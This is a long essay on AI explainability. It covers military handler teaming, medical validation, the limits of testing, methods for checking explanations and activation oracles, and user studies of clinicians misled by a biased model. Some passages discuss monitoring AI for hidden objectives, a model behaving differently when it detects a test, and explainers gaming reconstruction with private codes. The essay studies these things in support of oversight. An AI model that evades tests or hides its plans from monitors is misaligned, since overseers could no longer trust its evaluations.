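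A system can also be understandable without being fully predictable. Holland Michel imagines a very reliable drone that maps a network of tunnels. The people who send it in can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels and of a program that follows fixed rules. What matters is whether someone can say how the drone would respond to a given situation.

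Wood thinks the best person to judge how an opaque system will behave is someone like the handler of a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but after long training together, the handler can usually predict what the dog will do and recognise the situations in which it may misbehave. An animal psychologist might know far more about what drives dogs and still predict this dog less well.

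Wood's dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, and Wood responds differently to each. When Buddy knows food is nearby, he sniffs a little faster and more frantically, and Wood has to put him on the leash at once. Wood could explain this accurately to a stranger, but the explanation would only help someone who already knows how Buddy normally sniffs.

Wood therefore wants people and opaque systems to train together from development through use, with a dedicated handler for each system or small group of linked systems. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) calls this the "humans-as-handlers" approach.

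Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs is imperfect. A dog gives its handler signs of what it is about to do, whereas the truck classifier may show only a label and a probability. A software update can also change a classifier's behaviour overnight, and much of what its user had learned would then be out of date. But software is easier to handle than a dog in one respect, because experience with one copy should carry over to every other copy of the same version.

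The argument rests on analogy, and Wood reports no experiment that compares handlers with operators who receive explanations. Training and explanations might work together, since the radiologists in DARPA's programme apparently learned from explanations to predict the software's answers, which is the skill a handler needs. Wood accepts that knowing a system's reasons might help soldiers learn its limits faster. An explanation that takes too long to read in combat could still help in training.

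Critics argue that people can't predict a system without understanding it. Article 36, an organisation that works on weapons policy, argues that people who don't sufficiently understand an autonomous weapon lose the ability to predict it. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) also puts understanding first. The disagreement is partly about how much understanding is sufficient, since a good handler understands a great deal, and partly about unfamiliar conditions. A handler who has never seen the classifier work in snow can't use experience to predict how it will do there, but someone who knew that it relied on the ground could guess that it would do badly.

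### Why a common explanation could mislead operators

One of the main attractions of a single explanation method is that analysts wouldn't have to learn a new display when the army changed supplier. Wood fears that they, or their commanders, would conclude that they didn't have to learn the new classifier either, a belief he calls "one training fits all".

Suppose that the old classifier often mistook ambulances for trucks, and the new one mistakes buses for trucks. Both highlight the parts of the photograph that mattered most. An experienced analyst is suspicious when the highlighting falls on an ambulance's square body, but accepts similar highlighting on a bus because it never accompanied a mistake before. The analyst learned when to distrust the highlighting from the old classifier, and those lessons don't fit the new one. A fuller explanation might reveal the difference, but Wood expects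 that any explanation short enough to use in combat will omit many of the subtle factors behind a decision.

He also describes a more serious version of the mistake, in which commanders decide that anyone who reads explanations carefully can operate a system without training on it. Explainability would then become a "check box", a requirement a weapon can meet even though nobody can predict what it will do.

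Wood is predicting how institutions will behave and has no data on how often the prediction would come true. It is plausible, though, because a shared display saves money only if the army cuts some training. An army could guard against the problem by requiring practice on each new system, including its typical mistakes, even when its explanations look familiar. It would then still have to train people on each system separately, even though the software was general.

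Wood illustrates the dangers of bad teamwork with the USS Vincennes, an American missile cruiser whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface, and poor communication between units, and thinks that an explainable Aegis would not have fixed these. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because a poor interface is partly a failure to give the crew information in a form they can use, and a good explanation is supposed to do that.

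### The same argument in medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Some medical ethicists conclude that hospitals should judge AI by whether it works, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it will lead to more deaths.

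They would have regulators treat an AI system much like a drug instead of relying on explanations. Regulators would approve it only for specific tasks on which it had proved accurate. Developers would test it on data from several settings, look for the conditions in which it becomes unreliable, and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy after adopting it.

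Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also recommend rigorous validation on both the developers' own data and outside data, and caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations can be useful for describing a model in general, but not for judging its output on one patient, because users often can't tell whether a single explanation makes sense. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. This is close to Wood's division between engineers and operators.

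The replacements for explanations differ, however, because a trial gives an error rate for many patients, whereas a handler judges whether a particular machine is about to make a mistake. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls relying on tested performance "reliabilism". A hospital could adopt it without assigning any handlers, but Wood would probably consider testing alone inadequate for a weapon.

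Cinà and colleagues answer that developers should test every medical system thoroughly whether or not it comes with explanations, so testing and explaining are not alternatives. They also question the comparison with drugs, pointing out that only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine because its users need to know something about how it can go wrong. Trials are also slow and expensive, often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice, and can quickly go out of date. If an explanation reveals that a model relies on something medically absurd, its developers can drop the model before paying for a trial.

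They also think the objection to explaining single cases applies mainly to images. When software highlights part of a scan, a doctor can't tell what the model recognised there. But if the software lists a patient's glucose level as a factor, the doctor knows what that means and can compare it with other evidence.

### What tests can miss

Suppose the truck classifier labels 3,000 test photographs without a mistake. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be

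$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. The army can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, as long as the photographs it takes in use resemble those in the test. Now suppose that winter comes, one photograph in ten shows a vehicle under snow, and the classifier gets half of these wrong. The error rate is then about 5%, or 50 times the limit, although the calculation was correct for the conditions of the test.

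Testers can add a condition such as snow once they think of it, but UNIDIR (2021) warns that autonomous systems will also fail in ways nobody can anticipate. It calls these failures "known unknowns" because people know they will happen but not what they will be. Tests may also not satisfy the law. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process that nobody can explain can count as discriminating.

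A model can also pass a test for a reason that will later fail, as the newsgroup classifier did by relying on the word "Posting". Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home might have sent away the people who most needed treatment. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, since those patients had received the same extra care. The researchers discovered it because a readable set of rules, trained on the same records, contained the same pattern.

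Defenders of validation say that the network correctly predicted who was likely to die given normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision on which nobody had tested it. They are right, but somebody has to notice that the prediction and the decision differ, and in this case people noticed because of a readable model.

Wood's side has a stronger argument that explanations also fail when conditions change, so an explanation that nobody has checked in snow is no safer than an unchecked classifier. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* points out that people often turn to post-hoc explanations when a model meets unfamiliar data, although these explanations are unstable and may poorly reflect the model's logic. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* adds that a model could stay accurate in a new clinic while relying on different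 features, so developers need to test its explanations there as well as its accuracy.

An unreliable explanation can still suggest a useful test. If the highlighting falls on the churned mud, an engineer can rerun the classifier without the mud, and loses only a few minutes if the explanation was wrong. A commander who acts on the same explanation without a test may attack the wrong vehicle. This supports Wood's view that explanations should go mainly to designers and people who trace faults. It also supports Cinà and colleagues, because the tests would be worse without the explanations.

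### Which systems the argument fits

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that "AI" covers too many different things for any single verdict, and that people should debate particular systems and uses instead. It surveys military systems from facial recognition to software that schedules aircraft maintenance. Ethnic bias, for example, is a serious concern with Clearview AI's facial recognition but much less so with Primer's software for intercepted speech, which might instead misread a harmless local expression as suspicious. The same caution applies to any general verdict on explanations, including the one Wood reached in his article on explainability two years earlier.

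His argument fits best where the task is narrow, mistakes are easy to see and the software seldom changes. For example, Airbus has demonstrated autonomous aerial refuelling, where the main question is whether the aircraft can refuel safely. Testers can largely answer that by repeating the manoeuvre many times.

It fits less well when a weapon has to recognise targets. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to fixed targets without an operator in an emergency, using software trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these images would make at most 9.25 hours of film, and doubt that this is enough. Playing time is a poor measure, because successive frames of a film are nearly identical and well-chosen photographs could be far more varied. But the number of images doesn't show how varied they are, so an army considering the missile would need to know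 which conditions they covered.

Teaming becomes harder as the number of machines grows. Several countries are developing uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside a human pilot who commands them. Wood and colleagues note that each additional aircraft adds to the demands on the pilot, and that faster combat creates pressure to leave the human out. Swarms of drones may coordinate in ways that no human can follow, and it is hard to see how anyone could know such a swarm as well as a handler knows a dog.

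Operators of some decision-support systems rarely learn whether the system was right. According to press reports based on interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender system ranks people as possible targets using clues such as phone contacts and frequent changes of address. An operator who approves a name may never find out whether the person was a fighter. The operator then learns from experience what the software usually recommends, but not when it is wrong. Testers have the same difficulty, because they need cases with known answers.

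Testing is least suited to a general language model used for planning. Users can ask it anything, so testers can't sample all the conditions it will be used in, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Tests can still give good reasons not to use a model. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European policy institute cep, cites emerging evidence that leading language models behave dangerously in simulated crises. Safe behaviour in those simulations would be weaker evidence for using a model, since the next real crisis will differ from them.

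How an army uses a language model matters as much as the technology. The US Department of Defense's GAMECHANGER uses one to search the department's own rules, and users can read the documents it finds. They can judge whether a document is relevant without knowing why the tool returned it, although they may not notice a relevant one that it missed.

The aim of making AI predictable also conflicts with using it for planning. Wood and colleagues describe wargaming software that plays millions of simulated games and finds strategies human commanders might never consider. An officer who could predict its plans would have little need for it. The officer can check a plan's distances and fuel without any explanation of the model. But those checks may not reveal that the plan works only because the simulation left something out, such as the possibility that the enemy surrenders or that a bridge is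 too weak for tanks.

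## Whether an explanation can be checked on a task where nobody knows the right one

Testers can score a truck classifier because someone knows which test photographs show trucks. To score an explanation of its labels the same way, they would have to know whether the classifier relied on the tarpaulin, the mud or something else, which is usually what they are trying to learn from the explanation.

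*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three supported it only with a few examples that looked sensible. Appearance is a poor guide, because an odd explanation can come from a bad method or from a bad model. If an explanation highlights the mud in a photo, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier relies on mud. Asking users to judge the explanations doesn't solve this. Some researchers cited in the review warn that users favour simple explanations close to what they expected, which penalises methods that show what the network does.

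How hard a claim is to check also depends on its subject. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates claims about the text a model has read, about the contents of one activation, and about the model's whole computation, including what it plans. Anyone can check the first kind against the text. But people who monitor AI systems mostly want to know what the model plans or intends, and they can't determine that by reading the text, so researchers have turned to indirect tests.

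### Randomising the model

The inventors of SmoothGrad wrote that, without known right answers, they would follow earlier work and judge saliency maps by eye. In 2018, as Chaszczewicz recounts, Adebayo and colleagues applied a stricter test, based on the idea that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network has learned nothing. They replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, and separately trained networks on images with random labels. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed. Most of the others produced much the same map every time. Given a handwritten zero, their maps showed a neat zero even for a network that could do no better than guess. Adebayo and colleagues noted that such maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in any image.

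The test is less decisive than it first looked. For some methods, numerical comparisons detected a change in the maps that people couldn't see. In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued that failing the test doesn't show that a method is insensitive to the model in general, because with some combinations of method and task, the network's design alone is enough to produce sensible-looking maps. Passing proves even less, since the map only has to change. A method that computed the correct scores and then shuffled them among the pixels would pass. Researchers can run the test on almost any network whose parameters they have, whatever its task, but it only detects methods whose maps depend too little on the model.

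### Deleting inputs, and the dispute over attention weights

Another test is to delete whatever the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. A familiar problem is that the altered input may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Faber and colleagues pointed out a second problem in 2021. Suppose a classifier labels a vehicle as military if it has either a tarpaulin or camouflage paint, and the truck in the photograph has both. Deleting the tarpaulin leaves the label unchanged, so an explanation that correctly marks the tarpaulin as important fails the test.

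Researchers also disagreed about what such experiments prove, most openly over attention weights. In an example from Jain and Wallace (2019), a model reads that John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and is asked where Sandra is. It gives the most weight to the second "garden", which looks like a good explanation. Jain and Wallace found that across their datasets attention weights did not consistently match two other measures of importance, gradients and the effect of leaving out one word. When they shuffled the weights, the answer often barely changed, and they could often find very different weights that gave nearly the same answer. In the example, they could shift the attention to the first "garden" with almost no effect on the output. They concluded that attention is not explanation.

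Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not explanation*. They set aside datasets on which a model with attention did no better than one that weighted every word equally, since attention could hardly explain anything there. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one input at a time, which doesn't show that any single model would behave that way. When they trained a complete model to use misleading weights, the weights it learned were closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's had been, and they were less useful than the originals to a simpler network that reused them. In their view, the experiments had not ruled out attention weights as explanations, even though the weights are not the one true account of the model.

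Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith found that deleting the words with the highest gradients flipped a model's decision more easily than deleting those with the most attention. Vashishth and colleagues answered that all these critics and defenders had studied one type of language task, and that attention explained more in others. A 2022 review still described the debate as open. By then researchers disagreed as much about which experiments count as evidence as about attention itself, and Vashishth's result suggests that no single conclusion about attention would hold for every task.

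### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also build a task for which they know the right explanation. They did this to test GNNExplainer, a 2019 method for explaining graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. GNNExplainer searches for the small part of a graph that most influenced the output. The researchers generated random graphs and planted a pattern in them, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, that determined the right class. An explainer scored well if it found the planted pattern.

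Faber and colleagues showed that scoring an explainer against a cause planted in the data can mislead, because the network may not use that cause. If there are two classes, each with its own pattern, the network can learn to answer "class 0" unless it finds the pattern for class 1. It then never uses the class 0 pattern, and an explainer that correctly reports this gets a lower score. The network may also need only part of a pattern, or it may have learned the task badly. An explainer can also score well by picking the nearest nodes, without using the network at all.

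The comparisons that followed, which Chaszczewicz collects, had different winners:

| Test graphs | Best explainer |
|---|---|
| The original generated graphs | Simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by their links and ignores the model |
| Newer generated graphs with a known cause | SubgraphX, a method designed for graphs, in one study; in another, it varied with the dataset |
| Three real datasets, adapted to have one right explanation | Gradient methods |
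| Ten real datasets with no known cause | Plain gradient saliency |
| A different set of real datasets | SubgraphX |
| Malware analysis | Gradient methods |

Amara and colleagues ran the test on ten real datasets and used the results to build a decision tree for choosing an explainer. On a new dataset, the best method was one the tree never recommended. The studies differed in measures and networks as well as data, so the datasets may not explain all of the variation. Even so, someone with a new task could not have relied on any of these rankings.

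### Whether an oracle knows when it is right

A safer approach is to plant the cause in the model, as researchers did with the secret-word models from the oracle tests. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used such models in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* to test whether an oracle's confidence predicts its accuracy. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They tested five confidence methods on each of four oracles. Each test used 6,000 samples, which combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the secret-keeping models and three questions for the oracle.

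The table shows how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the confidence | Range over four oracles |
|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen word when the oracle must pick from the 20 words | 0.92–0.96 |
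| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked about confidence | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence number the oracle wrote was worthless, although it would be the easiest measure for an analyst to use. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. Giving the oracle the list of 20 words worked best and also raised its accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and were often generic, like "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle picked the right word when given the list, so it had more information than it wrote down. Bauer and colleagues found something similar with yes-or-no questions about flattery.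 One oracle tended to answer "No" and scored 50%, no better than chance, but the probabilities behind its answers separated the cases with a score of 0.83.

An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no list of candidates and no solved examples. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest and most important case. Agreement among sampled answers still helps, because the auditor can start with the answers that come up most often. On a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, which raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four answers in five. However, the auditor can't use agreement to catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time. We also don't know whether a confidence score that works for secret words would work for questions about a model's plans, where there are no exact answers to check the score against.

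### Predicting what the model will do

Another approach is to derive a prediction from the explanation and test it by running the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this for the behaviour of language models. Each investigation produces an explanation of some behaviour and includes experiments that edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour then occurs. The explanations are often compelling, but many are probably wrong in part, so the researchers don't use them as the right answers. Instead, they turn the experiments into claims that an edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function, and the claim was that renaming the function's parameters from max and min to a and b would change how often this happened.

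A claim counts as true if the edit moved the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it moved the frequency by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because each was a hypothesis that had seemed worth testing. Anyone can then score an explainer, without knowing the full explanation, by whether its output helps a reader tell the true claims from the false ones. Because the reader might have guessed correctly from the prompt alone, the test measures whether explanations improve on predictions made from the original text, according to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

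The test leaves out effects between 15 and 50 points, which may be the ones people most need help with. Like deletion, it can also miss a cause that has a backup. Any text that leads to correct predictions scores well, even if it describes the wrong mechanism, so the test measures only how useful the text is for prediction. That may be enough for a commander who wants to know whether the label would stay the same if the background changed.

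### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder seems to offer a check that needs neither a known answer nor an experiment. But an explanation can score well without being true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "truck" wherever it would have written "bus", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before using them. If *s* is the swap, *R* the reconstructor and *z* any explanation, then

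$$R\bigl(s^{-1}(s(z))\bigr) = R(z)$$

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, although every statement about trucks and buses is now false. Denamganaï uses this argument to prove that we can't tell from a reconstruction score, however high, what a reader will learn from the text.

In practice, the trained systems do not seem to have invented a private language on that scale, and the words mostly keep their ordinary meaning. The more practical problem is what the training rewards. Lek and colleagues show that when activations are scaled to length 1, the smallest error the reconstructor can expect after reading *z* is

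$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that fit the text. Imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four is zero, so the expected error is 2. The true statement "It is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is still zero and the error is still 2, so the verbaliser gains nothing by writing it. Meanwhile a false detail earns a reward whenever it happens to help the reconstructor.

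Lek and colleagues had a language model split explanations into single claims and compare each with the text that the target had read. In four explainers that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The explanations were still informative, since a reader who saw nothing else could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When the researchers trained their own explainers for three models, confabulation and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved.

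These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because an explanation can be right about something that isn't in the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 planned its rhyme, the word "rabbit" wasn't in the prompt, so this method would have counted a correct mention of it as unsupported. Other errors contradict the text. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three other names.

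Changing the reward helps. In Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation and uses the text to sharpen it. If the copy lies somewhere between up and right, "It is horizontal" is enough to identify the direction as right, so it earns a reward. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 61% for one model, down from 78% with the team's own explainer trained the usual way, and it fell by 9 to 12 points for the other two models. The explanations were about as useful as before, but most claims still had no support.

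Training an explainer starts from guesses written by Claude, and a robustness experiment that Denamganaï cites tested how much those guesses matter. The researchers trained one explainer for a small open model in the normal way, and a second from statements that Claude had made false on purpose. They called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, as judged by a Claude model. The normal explainer's share of plausible claims fell from 21% at the start of reconstruction training to 7.6% at the end. The second explainer's share was 0.7% at the end, but its reconstruction score was 0.68, almost the same as the normal explainer's 0.70.

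Training did remove text that carried no information. When the researchers added a sentence about the need to destroy Carthage to every starting guess, it disappeared within 100 steps. False statements survived, perhaps because they varied with the activation in a way the reconstructor could learn, or because the few true parts, such as the last word of the text, provided most of the information needed for reconstruction. The model was small and the training set was limited. Anthropic's explainer for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about a text's theme judged plausible, though only 24% of its claims about details were. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so the score can't be used to tell which explainer is more truthful.

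### Telling a true account from a similar false one

A monitor could still find mostly false explanations useful if they helped it to reject false accounts. Denamganaï tested this on about 95 conversations for each of two open models. A language model wrote a true account of some aspect of each conversation, then up to eight rivals that changed one or two details. Another language model read the explanation and picked an account. The score is

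$$\frac{A - F}{1 - F}$$

where *A* is how often the true account outranks a rival, and *F* is the same figure when the reader gets an explanation from a different conversation. With *F* at 0.56 and *A* at 0.615, the explanation has closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect result.

Readers of the explanations scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, while readers of the conversation scored at least 92%. For the first model, monitors scored much higher, between 58% and 74%, when they only had to tell which conversation an explanation described. The explanations conveyed the subject but lost the details. An activation oracle did no better, at 19%, but this is weak evidence about oracles in general because it was tested only with the prompt "Describe this text." and on a layer outside its training.

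Nobody needs an explainer for these accounts, since the conversation is available to read. Denamganaï therefore added a question that reading the conversation can't answer: whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Rerunning the model without the hint established the truth. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors who read them recovered little information about its influence.

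*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that models can pass the reconstruction test with the gist of a text or with private codes, and that training against the test leads to gaming. It proposes training the model being examined so that a simple probe can read chosen content from its activations. In a small test setting, this raised the share of that content an auditor could check from 37% to 100%. The auditor then has something independent to compare the explanation with. But someone must choose the content in advance and persuade the developer to retrain the model, and a general explainer was supposed to make this kind of task-specific work unnecessary.

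### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin's objection, that an explanation which always matched the model would be the model, has several formal versions. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the argument's definition, which requires an explanation to be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". Few explanations that people accept from one another would meet that standard. A survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), notes that the argument treats an explanation as a proof.

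Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity *K* of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Let *f* be the model and *g* a simpler function offered as its explanation. Then for some constant *c*,

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for some input } x$$

The proof is by contradiction. If *g* matched *f* on every input, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would be less complex than assumed.

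The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an image of random dots that no drone would photograph. It doesn't limit how good the explanation can be on the photographs an army takes, and Rao also shows that an explanation of a limited region can be much simpler and still accurate there. A stronger result shows that for nearly all yes-or-no functions picked at random, any explanation much shorter than the function's own shortest program is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. That result may not apply to a network that has learned to recognise trucks, because such a network is far from random.

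Rao also concludes that the necessary length grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which seems too strong. The exponential figure comes from one way of constructing an explanation, so it is only an upper bound on the necessary length. Rearranging Rao's lower bound on the error shows only that the length must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the model's performance. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to recompute the model's exact output probabilities. Leaving out small terms, they prove that

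$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L\,|e| \;\geq\; C(y \mid x)$$

Here *Q* is the probability that the model gives to the right output *y* for the input *x*, |*e*| is the length of the explanation in characters, *L* is the number of bits per character, and *C* is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The explanation yields the model's output probabilities, and a short code can then pick out *y* if the model gives it a high probability. Together they make a program that produces *y* from *x*, so the length of that program must be at least *C*. If the right outputs are complex and the model gives them high probability, a completely faithful explanation therefore has to be long.

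This limit matters for a model that writes pages of text, but hardly matters for the truck classifier. The classifier outputs one label from a short list, so *C* is only a few bits and almost any explanation is long enough. The limit does matter if the explanation must also reproduce the classifier's activations. Even for language models, Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They leave open what limits apply to partly faithful explanations.

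These theorems all concern explanations that substitute for the whole model, or for its complete output on some input. Like Rudin's objection, they don't rule out short statements that are true but partial, and a test can focus on those.

### A check that would carry over

The graph benchmarks suggest that a score earned on one task will not be valid for the next, but a scoring procedure could be reused if it didn't require anyone to know the right explanation. It would need explanations specific enough to be wrong. Suppose an explainer for the truck classifier reports that the label depends on the tarpaulin and the wheels together, and that the mud is irrelevant. A tester can then predict that removing either the tarpaulin or the wheels will bring the classifier's output below 0.5, and that replacing the mud with tarmac will barely change it. The tester makes each edit to the photograph,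 runs the classifier, and checks the prediction against the output.

Three further conditions follow from the experiments. The tester has to mix the predictions with false ones that sound just as likely, because explanations that convey only the subject do well when the alternatives are easy to rule out. The tester also needs to know how well people predict without the explanation, or with one written for a different photograph. The explainer's confidence has to come from something measurable, such as agreement among repeated answers, and the tester has to compare that confidence with the results on the new task.

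If analysts correctly predicted the effects of 150 of 200 edits without the explanations and 185 with them, there would be some reason to trust the explanations for photographs like those. After a snowfall, the tester would have to take new photographs and repeat the test, but could use the same method. The method would also work for a language model, with edits to the prompt instead of the image.

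Such a test would still depend on someone choosing which changes to try, and a cause that nobody thought of would go untested unless the explainer mentioned it. Some claims also can't be tested this way. A tester can remove a hint and see whether the answer changes, but there is no obvious edit that would show whether a model intends to deceive its user next month. For such claims, the best available evidence is how well an explainer has done on models in which researchers planted secrets. The most careful of those tests so far used 20 secret words.

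## Whether explanations improve human decisions, and on which tasks

An explanation can pass every check against the model and still not improve the analyst's decisions. The analyst may ignore it, misread it, or learn something true about the classifier that doesn't help in deciding whether the vehicle is a truck. Researchers can find out whether an explanation helps only by observing people as they make decisions with it.

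### What a sound study compares

The simplest sound experiment has three groups. Some analysts label the photographs without help, some also see the classifier's label, and some see the label with an explanation. The difference between the last two groups is what the explanation adds, which the anaesthetists' study could not measure. It also helps to give some people meaningless explanations, since simply having more on the screen may make them take more care.

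A single accuracy figure can hide two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measured over-reliance as the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept. If the system is right with frequency *q*, people accept its right answers with frequency *a*, and they replace its wrong answers with right ones with frequency *r*, then

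$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)\,r$$

Suppose the truck classifier is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, analysts accept 85% of its correct labels and fix half of its wrong ones, so they are right 78% of the time. Explanations that only make analysts more trusting might lead them to accept 95% of the correct labels but fix only 20% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy would rise to 80%, and the explanations would seem to help. But if the classifier's accuracy fell to 60% after a snowfall, analysts who behaved the same way would be right 65% of the time with explanations and 71% without them.

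Some studies can't show whether explanations improve people's judgment or only make them more willing to agree with the AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so any increase in agreement would have counted as an improvement.

Asking people whether they trust or like an explanation is easier than measuring its effect on their decisions, but their answers can be misleading. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their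 confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. People may be reluctant to reconsider an answer they have just settled on, which could hide a small benefit from the explanation, but that wouldn't account for the increase in confidence.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues. Among 301 participants, longer explanations from a language model increased confidence in its answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

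Many researchers never test whether explanations improve decisions. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened 274 papers on healthcare applications for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They excluded 84 that had no user study and another 18 whose participants had no relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged breast cancer predictions.

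### Clinicians shown a biased model

US regulators have asked developers of medical AI to make its logic transparent, partly so that clinicians can catch its mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians catch such mistakes. The study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients whose breathing had failed, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

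The clinicians first diagnosed two cases without help. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

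| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This doesn't rule out a useful effect, since 7.2 points would be more than half of the loss. But even with heatmaps, clinicians did clearly worse than they had alone.

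This result matters for general explainability because the heatmaps were apparently faithful. They correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. To benefit from them, a clinician had to notice that the highlights were outside the lungs, realise that the bones revealed the patient's age, conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut, discard its prediction, and then diagnose the patient without it.

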